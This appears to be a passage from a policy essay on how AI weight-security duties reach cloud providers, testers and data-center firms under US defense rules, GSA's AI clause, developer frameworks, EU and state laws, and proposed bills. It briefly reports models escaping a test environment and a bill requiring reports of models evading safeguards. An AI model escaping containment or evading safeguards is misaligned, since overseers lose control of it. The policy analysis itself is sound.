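Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the department's cloud within days of the report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review, and the department later sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and required an outside audit. In September 2025 the department revised its security guide for cloud providers to exclude personnel in adversary countries and to require technically qualified escorts and better records of what escorted workers did.

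Congress then wrote a stricter rule into law. According to GovWin, section 1692 bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other designated countries from the department's cloud systems, even if a US citizen supervises them. The ban covers maintenance, administration and "any direct or indirect access", and the department must review its existing cloud contracts for violations. GovWin advises contractors to check the citizenship of staff on these contracts and to expect audits of their subcontractors.

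A cloud provider can apply the restriction to these jobs without breaching 8 U.S.C. 1324b because a statute now requires it. The statute doesn't authorize the same restriction on a commercial project. The ban would have stopped the arrangement with the engineers in China. It also covers a Chinese citizen who has lived in Seattle for 20 years, but it doesn't cover an escorted engineer in a country that isn't on the list. In that case, security still depends on whether the escort understands the engineer's commands.

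### Two proposals in Congress

On September 29, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would extend the government's interest in personnel beyond classified work and cloud systems to AI developers. The bill would give the department 180 days to issue regulations requiring large AI contractors to report on their security.

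The bill would cover only companies that meet two tests, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), which cites the bill's text. A company must have, or be seeking, Defense Department contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, counting its affiliates, or use a model from a company that did. A software firm that builds military products on such a company's model would therefore meet the second test. The $100 million threshold is low enough to include the largest deals. The department's 2025 contracts with four frontier AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

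With any bid, covered companies would describe how they vet personnel, control access, secure their supply chains, and guard against insider threats and theft of model weights. They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would also have to report who has access to the weights, along with break-ins, sabotage and episodes in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have 72 hours after discovery to report a development that posed an acute national security risk, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability in a model after finding that it was material.

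The 72-hour duty would cover a developer's own commercial weights, which clause 7012 usually doesn't. A company that knowingly lied in one of the repeated certifications to win or keep a contract could face a False Claims Act case.

S. 5601 would mostly require disclosure, though. As Vincent and The Vanguard USA describe it, a developer with weak vetting could comply by accurately reporting that its vetting was weak, and the department would then have to decide whether to keep buying. Neither account mentions a duty on subcontractors. The contract test depends on a company's own dealings with the department, so G, which has a small testing job from A, would owe the department nothing directly. A would still have to report on its supply chain and on who can reach the weights, and it could hardly do that without asking B and G about their staff. A would therefore have a reason to collect the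 information, but the department would have no direct claim on G if G refused to provide it.

Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas proposed a milder amendment to the House's fiscal year 2027 defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) would have the Secretary of Defense issue voluntary guidance within 180 days on insider threats, espionage and other personnel risks. The guidance would identify the roles, models and infrastructure that need extra protection, and recommend vetting, monitoring and access controls in proportion to the sensitivity of the access. The department would assess the risks and update its guidance within a year, then report to Congress by July 2028. The amendment expressly provides that contractors need not adopt any of the measures.

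Jackson's definition of a covered contractor has no minimum contract size. It includes any contractor that develops, maintains or operates AI systems for the department and has access to the systems, models or related technical information. The definition doesn't mention subcontractors, and it might not cover a tester that only evaluates a model. A could write the department's recommendations into its contract with G, which would make them binding on G. But A couldn't use them to justify hiring by citizenship, because voluntary guidance is not a legal requirement under 8 U.S.C. 1324b.

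Neither proposal is law. S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it or attach it to another bill. The House allowed votes on only 320 listed amendments to the defense bill, according to the Congressional Record (2026), so filing the other proposal as an amendment didn't guarantee it a vote. The House passed the defense bill on July 22. The summary in MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* (2026) includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but no insider threat guidance.

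Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version on July 14. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that by December 3, Senate leaders were preparing to combine a negotiated defense bill with a stopgap spending measure before government funding expired on December 11. Either proposal could still appear in the final text.

### Whether more screening would stop insiders

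Critics of stricter vetting argue that it would drive away people the industry needs without catching many spies. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker* (2023) estimated that 38 percent of top AI researchers at US institutions came from China and 37 percent from the United States, based on where they earned their undergraduate degrees. A citizenship rule across AI suppliers would exclude some of the researchers from China and worry many of the others. After the Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 US-based scientists of Chinese descent for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), and 72 percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. Engineers facing a company's background check are in a different position from university scientists facing federal prosecutors, but AI developers'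 suppliers recruit from the same pool.

The evidence that screening finds spies is also poor, partly because spies are rare. In a 2003 review of polygraphs, the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. Even if the test were as accurate as a generous estimate suggests, a threshold strict enough to catch eight spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, so only about one in 200 people flagged would be a spy. Background checks work differently, but an imperfect search for something this rare still tends to flag mostly innocent people. G may have only 50 employees and no spies, in which case everyone flagged would be innocent.

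Some insiders have done nothing that vetting could find when they are hired. Google hired the engineer Linwei Ding in 2019, and prosecutors said he began copying its AI files three years later. Later checks can also miss insiders. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

Banks used Ding's conviction in January 2026 to argue the other side. In an October letter described in IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he warned that a malicious insider could steal weights, expose military uses of AI or plant a backdoor in a system that US forces rely on. He accepted that leading developers already have security programs but doubted that companies could handle the threat alone. The letter didn't identify any new espionage at the department's AI partners. Its better argument is that one person who copies a model's weights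 can do damage that nobody can undo. A check that rarely catches anyone may be justified on that basis, as long as it does little harm to innocent people.

That burden depends heavily on what happens to the people a check flags. Refusing to hire 1,600 people to exclude eight would be ruinous, but logging all 1,600 people's access to the weights more closely and requiring a colleague's approval for large downloads would be an inconvenience. Jackson's proposed guidance emphasizes sensitivity of access, so it seems closer to this approach than a citizenship ban does. The case for excluding people by nationality is strongest for those physically in China, whose government can compel them to cooperate. It is weaker for Chinese citizens settled in the United States, although Beijing can pressure some of them through their families.

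Identity checks have worked better than attempts to judge loyalty, but only when companies repeat them. In 2024 the security company KnowBe4 hired a North Korean operative who had used a stolen American identity to pass a background check and four video interviews. Its monitoring caught him when his new laptop began loading malware. Minh Vong, a US citizen in Maryland, got a job with a contractor on a Federal Aviation Administration software project and then let a man in Shenyang, China, use his credentials to do the work. Screening could confirm Vong's identity but not that he would do the work himself.

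A developer can guard against that kind of fraud without asking about anyone's nationality. A could require G's staff to prove their identity in person, work on machines that A supplies, and use individual accounts that A can monitor for logins from unexpected places. These measures would also have been more useful than a criminal-record search against the intruders who reached Mythos Preview, since court records don't list membership in online forums.

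## Cloud providers as subcontractors

A tester such as G has to see A's model to do its job, but cloud provider B only has to keep the machines running and usually has no reason to read what its customers store. B may also have thousands of other customers, and it can't tell whose files are sensitive. The defense rules therefore require the contractor to pick a cloud provider that meets a government standard, instead of relying on the usual flow-down to suppliers.

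### Who secures what

Cloud companies split security work with their customers, an arrangement the industry calls shared responsibility. When a customer rents basic computing power, the provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides machines among customers. The customer secures its own accounts, settings, encryption keys and data. If the customer rents a finished application such as email, the provider does more of this work, but the customer still decides who gets an account and what they can open.

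Either a cloud provider or its customer can cause a breach, even when the other does its job. In 2019 a hacker got through a badly configured firewall that Capital One ran on Amazon's cloud and copied the records of about 100 million people. A US bank regulator fined Capital One $80 million. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials, which customers could not have prevented by choosing better settings. The State Department discovered the intrusion partly because it had paid for more detailed logs.

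The same division affects how a contractor meets the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. The *FAQ* in Amazon Web Services' CMMC guidance describes this as "control inheritance," meaning a contractor can rely on the provider's work for some requirements, such as guarding the server rooms. A responsibility table lists each requirement and who meets it. The contractor can't inherit the decision to remove a former employee's account, because only the contractor knows that the person has left.

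### The defense conditions for storing CUI

Under clause 7012, as quoted in *CMMC Update* (Snodgrass, 2024), a contractor that uses an outside cloud provider to store, process or transmit covered defense information must "require and ensure" that the provider meets security requirements equivalent to the FedRAMP Moderate baseline. FedRAMP is the US government's security approval program for cloud services. The contractor must also ensure that the provider complies with the clause's rules on reporting incidents, submitting malicious software, preserving evidence and giving the department access for forensic work.

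FedRAMP's Moderate level is for information whose loss would cause serious harm, and its High level is for severe or catastrophic harm. The harm to a frontier developer if someone stole its weights seems closer to the High level.

For years, providers could claim equivalence based on a general security audit, an international certificate or their own statement that their controls were in line with the baseline, and assessors rarely objected, according to the IT firm Techvera. Since a department memo of December 2023, a provider without FedRAMP authorization must achieve 100 percent compliance with the baseline in an assessment by a FedRAMP-recognized firm, as Federal News Network's *DoD’s new memo puts stricter requirements on cloud providers* reports. It must also give the contractor its security plan, the assessor's plan and report, and a list of any weaknesses found. The provider must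 fix any open items on that list before it can claim equivalence, according to the National Law Review. ExecutiveGov (2024) adds that an outside firm should repeat the assessment every year and that a Defense Department assessment center will review the evidence.

A contractor that uses a FedRAMP-authorized provider isn't responsible for that provider's compliance with the baseline, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult. With an "equivalent" provider, the contractor has to judge the evidence itself, so a small machine shop may have to read hundreds of pages of security documents about a much larger company.

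The equivalence route is also stricter in one respect, since an authorized service can have known weaknesses if it has a plan to deal with them. The DoD Inspector General (2023) reported that defense officials had agreed to work with FedRAMP to ensure providers either fix vulnerabilities or document that someone has accepted the risk. Authorization therefore shows that the government reviewed the service and accepted its remaining risks, possibly including some the contractor would not accept.

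FedRAMP authorization doesn't by itself commit a provider to clause 7012's reporting and preservation duties. The contractor needs a separate promise from the provider, which may cover only certain products. Microsoft, for example, accepts these duties for the version of Microsoft 365 sold to defense contractors, but not for the ordinary commercial version. Preservation is also awkward on shared machines, because an image of an affected server could include other customers' data.

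A separate clause, DFARS 252.239-7010, applies when the department itself buys a cloud service. The service generally needs the department's own authorization, at a level that depends on the sensitivity of the data. The contractor must also pass the clause on to subcontractors that provide cloud services. If A sells the department access to a model running on B's servers, B may therefore need more than FedRAMP Moderate.

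### Managed service firms and encrypted files

Many small contractors also hire a managed service firm to run their computers. CMMC puts these firms in the broader category of external service providers, which Coalfire Federal (2024) summarizes as outside people, technology or facilities that a company uses to run its IT or cybersecurity. A firm counts only if its own equipment handles CUI or security protection data. Security protection data is information, such as logs and configuration files, that could help an attacker.

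A firm's requirements depend on whether it is a cloud provider and what data it handles. A cloud provider that handles controlled unclassified information (CUI) must meet the FedRAMP condition, according to the Department of Defense's CMMC guidance. A managed service firm that stores CUI on a system that isn't a cloud service doesn't need its own CMMC assessment, according to official answers reproduced by the security firm Echelon Cyber. But unless the firm has volunteered for one, it must be included in the contractor's assessment, according to TrustedSec's *CMMC Subcontractors and Service Providers*. TrustedSec also says that a cloud provider with security protection data but no CUI must meet the CMMC requirements instead of FedRAMP's.

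With outside certification suspended, a contractor usually has to assess its service firm as part of its self-assessment. This can be circular, because a small contractor may depend on the same firm to tell it whether its systems comply.

A contractor can't store CUI with a cloud provider that doesn't meet the FedRAMP Moderate baseline or its equivalent, even if the CUI is encrypted and the provider has no key. Summit 7's *How the DoW Tells Us to Scope Encrypted CUI* quotes an official answer that CUI "remains controlled until it is formally decontrolled", and the encrypted version keeps the same status.

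The new position surprised contractors who kept encrypted backups in ordinary cloud storage. Snodgrass (2025), in *CMMC Update*, writes that assessors had generally accepted this as long as the storage company couldn't get the key. The position also raises questions about network equipment that carries only encrypted CUI. The department accepts the risk of sending encrypted data over common carriers, such as the public internet, but some assessors now treat almost every other device on the route as holding CUI, which Snodgrass thinks goes too far.

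The argument for the rule is that a thief can copy encrypted files today and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to fail. That risk matters more for a weapon design that stays in service for 30 years than for model weights, which may lose most of their commercial value within a few years. Encryption also protects weights much less during training, when the chips normally need them in readable form. Confidential computing is meant to protect data in use by isolating it inside the processor.

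### Why a cloud provider refuses custom clauses

A cloud provider runs the same service for all its customers, so promising one of them limits on who may enter a server room, or a deadline for reporting incidents, could mean changing the whole operation, whereas an ordinary subcontractor can accept a flow-down clause by changing how it does one job. Providers mostly offer standard terms instead, and a small contractor can accept them or find another provider.

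Those terms may conflict with what the contractor has promised the government. *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start*, a 2026 article in the National Law Review, warns that most commercial AI platforms' standard terms don't prohibit training on customer data and that many claim the right to do it. The largest AI developers generally promise business customers that they won't train on their data by default, so the problem is probably worse with smaller tools.

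Cloud providers also hire other firms, which privacy contracts call sub-processors, to handle customer data for purposes such as technical support. Providers typically publish a list of these firms and give notice when it changes. A customer who objects to a new one can often do little more than stop using the service, which is a weak remedy for a company whose systems are built around that service.

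Providers show customers reports from outside auditors instead of letting customers inspect data centers themselves. Under Amazon's standard data-processing terms, a customer exercises any inspection rights it has through such an audit. One fair reason for this is security, since a data center that admitted thousands of customers' inspectors would be harder to protect. Still, the large providers have changed their terms for financial firms because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required those firms, since January 2025, to obtain rights of access, inspection and audit in cloud contracts that support critical functions.

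A frontier developer has more bargaining power than a machine shop. A customer as large as Anthropic can presumably negotiate terms on access, encryption keys and incident reports, but G, which might spend a few thousand dollars a month on cloud services, can't. If G copies A's test results or unpublished prompts to its own cloud account, the cloud provider's standard terms will govern them, however strict A's contract with B is.

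### What the substitutes prove

| Substitute for a custom clause | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP authorization | An outside firm tested the service and the government accepted its risks | The customer's own settings, and any products outside the authorization |
| Proven FedRAMP equivalence | An outside firm found that the service met every requirement | Whether the contractor understood the evidence |
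| General audit report | An auditor tested the controls that the provider described | Whether those controls suit the customer's data |
| Responsibility table | Who is supposed to do each task | Whether anyone does it |
| Government cloud region | The provider keeps the servers in the country and restricts who runs them | What those staff can do, and who instructs them |
| Dedicated cluster | No other customer shares the machines | Which employees, landlords and repair firms can reach them |

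Government cloud regions help protect against some foreign threats. Amazon's GovCloud, for instance, is in the United States and is run by US citizens. But location and formal access rules didn't stop Microsoft's engineers in China from directing work on Defense Department systems through digital escorts.

A dedicated cluster protects A from attacks by B's other customers, and it makes monitoring easier because all the traffic should be A's. But everyone who works in the building may know that the machines are A's. A technician who steals a drive from the cluster is also much more likely to get some of A's data than one who steals from a shared cloud, where a drive might hold fragments of many companies' files.

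These substitutes partly complement each other. A responsibility table, for example, is of little use without an audit of the tasks it assigns to the provider.

### Rented clusters, leased buildings and repair staff

Large training clusters need frequent physical work. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips in 2024, most of them from hardware faults. Developers regularly save the model's current weights in files called checkpoints so that a run can resume after a failure. The technicians who replace parts might work for B, C or server maker E, and they may handle drives that hold checkpoints.

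If the cluster holds CUI and B has FedRAMP authorization that covers it, the Moderate baseline requires B to control physical access, supervise maintenance workers who lack authorization, and wipe drives before they leave its control. B must also set personnel security rules for outside firms that help run the system, and monitor whether they follow them. These duties work much like a flow-down from B to C, except that they come from B's FedRAMP authorization rather than A's contract.

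| Task | What B owes | What C owes | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding the building | Proof for its assessor that the site meets the baseline | Locks, cameras and visitor logs, under its lease with B | A usually can't inspect the site |
| Replacing failed parts | Supervision of outside technicians and wiping of drives | Whatever help the lease requires | A may never learn who handled a drive |
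| Screening staff | Checks on its own staff and rules for outside staff | Screening to B's rules, if its staff have a covered role | A doesn't see the results |
| Reporting a theft | Reports under clause 7012, if A has obtained B's agreement | Notice to B, if the lease requires it | B can't report what C hasn't noticed or has kept to itself |

If the cluster instead holds only the weights of A's commercial model, Clause 7012 doesn't apply. B might also have no federal authorization for the cluster, particularly if it is a newer firm that specializes in AI chips. Protection of the weights then depends on A's contract with B and B's lease from C, so A's best chance to add safeguards is before B signs the lease. A could require B to include lease terms on visitors, repairs and theft reports, and to get A the right to inspect the building. A could also encrypt the checkpoints with keys that B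 and C can't reach, which would make a stolen drive much less useful.

### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for much of the US government, has proposed making contractors answer for AI companies further down the chain. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause published in March, covered any "service provider" that directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses an AI system without being a party to the government contract. A contractor that used such a company's system was "responsible for the Service Provider’s adherence to this clause", whether or not the company was a subcontractor.

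The draft required contractors and service providers to handle government data under "eyes off" procedures, which allowed human review only where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. They had to log and justify each instance of human access and let the government see the log. The draft also overrode conflicting commercial agreements, including the service provider's own.

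That override could settle a dispute between the government and the contractor, but it couldn't bind a cloud provider that hadn't signed the contract. The National Law Review article on the draft pointed out that a contractor might have no realistic way to make such a provider comply. GSA's purchasing schedules typically include vendors' standard terms, according to Mondaq's *GSA Delays Rollout Of AI Procurement Terms And Conditions* (2026), and the draft didn't mention those terms.

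GSA's second draft, published in June, set up four roles for companies that develop, operate, integrate and provide large language models, each with its own clause. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, wrote that the draft would impose substantial obligations on contractors that use these models to process government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model’s authorship", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

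GSA's final clause on buying large language models, issued on September 28, 2026, applies when a language model is a material feature of the system the government is buying and government data will go into or come out of the model. The contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, or operating and monitoring the AI, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that "subcontractor" includes any vendor that supplies the prime contractor or another subcontractor in connection with the contract and handles government data. A cloud provider can't avoid that definition by calling itself a utility, but it could argue that renting out servers isn't one of the listed AI tasks. FedScoop reports that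 hosting companies are allowed to access government data only as far as the contract work requires.

According to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the contractor is still responsible for complying with the clause even if it doesn't control the underlying model. But it now has to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, and it can show this with the subcontractors' written statements and existing FedRAMP, audit or certification documents. GSA has therefore accepted the cloud industry's preferred evidence. The clause still overrides contractors' commercial agreements, so a prime contractor whose cloud provider insists on conflicting standard terms may face incompatible obligations.

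MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect on October 19 for new GSA solicitations and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that remains in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent regulation. GSA has promised formal rulemaking with public comment but hasn't set dates. The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), published on November 17, describes the rulemaking as still to come.

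If A sells a chatbot to a civilian agency through GSA and runs it on B's servers, A is responsible for complying with the clause and must pass it on to B if B's work counts as operating the AI. A must report an incident that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovering it, so it needs B to commit to telling it about incidents quickly. C handles no data and falls outside the clause. The base model's weights remain A's property and aren't government data, so if someone copied them without affecting the agency's data or its use of the chatbot, the incident rule wouldn't require A to report the theft.

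## Frontier training without a government contract

If developer A trains its next model with its own money and no agency is involved, none of the clauses described so far apply. Clause 7012 covers the Defense Department's information and GSA's clause covers an agency's data, and this training run involves neither. B and G owe A only what their contracts promise, which depends on what A thought to ask for and had the bargaining power to get. C has contractual duties to B but none to A.

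Trade secret law fills part of the gap. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, A can sue someone who steals its weights, even if the thief works for C. But A must have taken reasonable measures to keep the weights secret, and a court would probably look at what A required of its suppliers. The lawsuit also comes after the copying, so to prevent a theft, A relies on its own security program and on the few laws that regulate developers or cloud companies directly.

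### RAND's security levels

The usual yardstick for protecting model weights comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. RAND listed 38 ways to steal them, including supply-chain attacks and recruiting insiders, and proposed five security levels. Each level describes the attackers a system at that level should usually be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop |
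|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations |

In 2024, RAND thought SL5, the top level of its security scale, was unattainable at the time and that developers would need government help to reach it. Later work has mostly applied the scale, and developers have begun citing it in their own policies. The SL5 Task Force has also begun drafting recommendations for that level.

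The levels apply to every place that holds a copy of the weights. If A's own systems meet SL3 but B's newest data center would stop only an opportunistic hacker, the weights effectively have only SL2 protection.

### What developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for the whole industry once models can replace scarce experts in making new chemical or biological weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic doesn't commit itself to that level, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For its own models, it promises to maintain or improve its current protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and to fund ambitious security research.

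ASL-3 is designed to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of a 186-page document. It doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop those attackers. Until May 2025, the only insiders the standard didn't cover were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised, according to the change log in Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic first applied ASL-3 that same month, to Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

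An engineer at cloud provider B with administrator rights over A's cluster has an insider's access but doesn't work for A. If ASL-3 treats that engineer as an insider, it requires little protection against them. If it treats B as an outside company, it requires keeping the weights from a business that controls the hardware, which would be very hard. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy required the company to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment with different safeguards, but they didn't clearly say which reading applies.

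Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights. Most of them restrict how people and programs log in to its systems: two people must approve access to the weights, staff need physical security keys, and privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour. Another caps outbound traffic, so that copying a frontier model's very large weight files takes long enough for someone to notice. None of the ten is obviously aimed at a technician who walks out of C's building with a drive. Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the controls from the public report without identifying which six.

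Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It is adding computing capacity from providers whose security is at different stages of maturity, and each new site gives attackers another target. According to rud.is, Anthropic also reasons that blocking other ways to copy a model, such as harvesting its answers in bulk, makes stealing the weights more attractive. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) argues that ASL-3 is already inadequate because the theft of Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, would be extremely bad.

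Anthropic's policy contains little about suppliers, though a designated safety officer reviews major contracts for consistency with it. Once AI automates research, the policy recommends limiting the ability of employees, contractors and even the chief executive to get around the company's rules on using its models. But Anthropic may redact its public Risk Reports to honor contracts with third parties, so outsiders can't check what the cloud providers agreed to.

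OpenAI and Google DeepMind are no more specific about suppliers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists supply-chain security and independent audits among the controls for its "High" capability models, but in terms general enough to apply to most software companies. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. Its September 2025 version recommends about SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. Google also shares Anthropic's view that one company's precautions are worth much less if its rivals don't match them. Google has fewer contracts to manage than Anthropic because it trains mostly on its own chips in its own data centers, but outside firms still make the chips and service some of the buildings.

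A developer can rewrite any of these frameworks, and suppliers aren't parties to them. A supplier has a duty under one only if the developer writes the relevant promise into their contract.

### Laws that bind the developer

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act generally presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The duty applies wherever the developer trained the model, and it covers the servers even if another company owns them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

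A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. That chapter requires signatories to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. They must keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and run background checks on employees and contractors who have access or could reasonably get it. They must also limit physical access to data centers and inspect them for unauthorized people and devices. Signatories can use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

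All of these duties fall on the developer. An example safety framework from the nonprofit METR (2025), based mainly on the code, is also written from a developer's point of view. A needs B's agreement to inspect C's building or confirm that B has checked its contractors, and B needs C's. A has good reason to insist, because it risks a fine under the code if B refuses, but the code gives it no way to compel B. The legal limits on private screening described earlier also restrict A's ability to check people in the United States.

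California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish details of how they prevent risks to public safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Large developers are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must write, publish and follow a framework, which must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Public reports on new models must also disclose whether third parties took part in testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, which describes the bill before it became law.

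SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that companies design their own risk practices under the law, and government bodies can verify what they say. Since a developer can be fined for breaking a promise in its framework, a cautious lawyer would advise against detailed promises about suppliers the developer doesn't control. Anthropic keeps two documents for related reasons. It explains that its Frontier Compliance Framework covers legal requirements, including how it protects weights, while its Responsible Scaling Policy stays voluntary. The SL4 recommendation is in the voluntary policy.

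The theft of weights alone doesn't trigger a report under SB 53, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorized access to weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied A's model from B's servers and used it quietly, A wouldn't have to tell California under that part of the definition. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, explicitly including the theft of weights, after they become aware of it. But A can't report a theft that B hasn't noticed or hasn't disclosed.

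New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Ziosi counts Illinois as another state with a framework inspired by California's. All three states regulate the developer, so a supplier such as B or G would have to follow a developer's framework only if its contract with the developer required it.

### The EU directive that reaches cloud providers

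The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, applies directly to cloud providers, data center operators and managed service firms. It covers most medium and large companies in listed sectors. AI development isn't a listed sector, but a developer that sells access to its models online may count as a cloud provider. Covered companies must manage their cybersecurity risks, including those from direct suppliers, and must consider each supplier's particular weaknesses and security practices. They must give the authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours.

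A 2024 EU regulation sets out what cloud, data center and managed service companies should put in their contracts with suppliers. Where appropriate, the contracts should include security requirements, background checks on the supplier's employees, prompt notice of incidents and a right to audit or to receive audit reports. They should also cover subcontracting and, if it is allowed, the security that subcontractors must provide. For a private training run, this is the closest equivalent to a defense flow-down. If B runs a cluster in Sweden and hires a firm to replace failed parts, EU law gives B a reason to check that firm's staff and to ask about anyone the firm hires in turn.

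But NIS2 covers the security of B's service in general and doesn't single out model weights, and A can't enforce it by suing C. Member states had to write it into their own laws by October 2024, and many were late. The directive also gives regulators much less power over a cluster in Texas that an American company uses only for training.

| Law | Who must comply | What it requires | How it reaches A's suppliers |
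|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable models sold in the EU | Security for weights and infrastructure; under the code, checks on contractors with access | Through A's contracts |
| NIS2 | Cloud, data center and managed service companies, among others | Risk management that includes direct suppliers | Directly for B and C where EU law covers them; by contract for their suppliers |
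| California's SB 53 | Large developers | A published framework that covers weight security | Through A's contracts |
| New York and Illinois laws | Large developers | Frameworks similar to California's | Through A's contracts |

### Proposals in Congress

No federal law sets security standards for weights that a developer trains and keeps for its own business. Section 1513 applies only under a Defense Department agreement. Several proposals in 2026 would go further, but most of them would also cover only the developer, not its cloud and chip suppliers.

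The FRONTIER Act is the broadest of the bills. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a committee to amend and vote on it in September. He wanted to add requirements for containing models after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in an incident that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Containment rules could matter a great deal to testers, because an outside firm such as G often runs the environment that is supposed to hold the model. If the rules bound only developers, A would have to pass them on to G by contract, as Anthropic did with its testing practices.

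Republican Senator Todd Young and Democratic Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, which has a companion bill in the House. It would direct the National Security Agency (NSA) to write a security playbook covering model development, training environments and the AI supply chain, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. The NSA would recommend protections for model weights and report to Congress within 180 days of enactment and again a year later, with a public version each time. SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook* adds that the guidance would cover insider threats and that the NSA would have to work with major AI developers, national laboratories and several agencies. Neither account lists cloud providers or data center operators among those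 the NSA must consult, although the agency would visit facilities.

The playbook would bind neither developers nor suppliers, but it could help A negotiate. B can easily refuse a small developer that asks for unusual terms, but a request that cites the NSA's published advice is a little harder to dismiss. If enough developers made the same request, B might change its standard service.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill and shared it with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The proposal behind it would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. They would have to publish safety plans, undergo regular reviews by registered outside evaluators and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Under Anthropic's June framework (2026),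 those incidents include the unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights even if no one is hurt, which would close the gap in California's definition. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports.

Anthropic had earlier suggested setting security requirements for AI companies and cloud providers through government contracts. It argued that these would work much like general regulation, because many developers train on the same clouds. The argument is sound where a provider runs a single service for all customers, but weaker where the provider keeps government customers in separate regions or, as with some newer AI clouds, has few government customers.

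In early November, Baker Botts described Anthropic's draft as one of several competing proposals in Congress. S. 5601, the FRONTIER Act and the NSA bill will all lapse in early January 2027 if Congress doesn't act.

### Supplier failures in 2026

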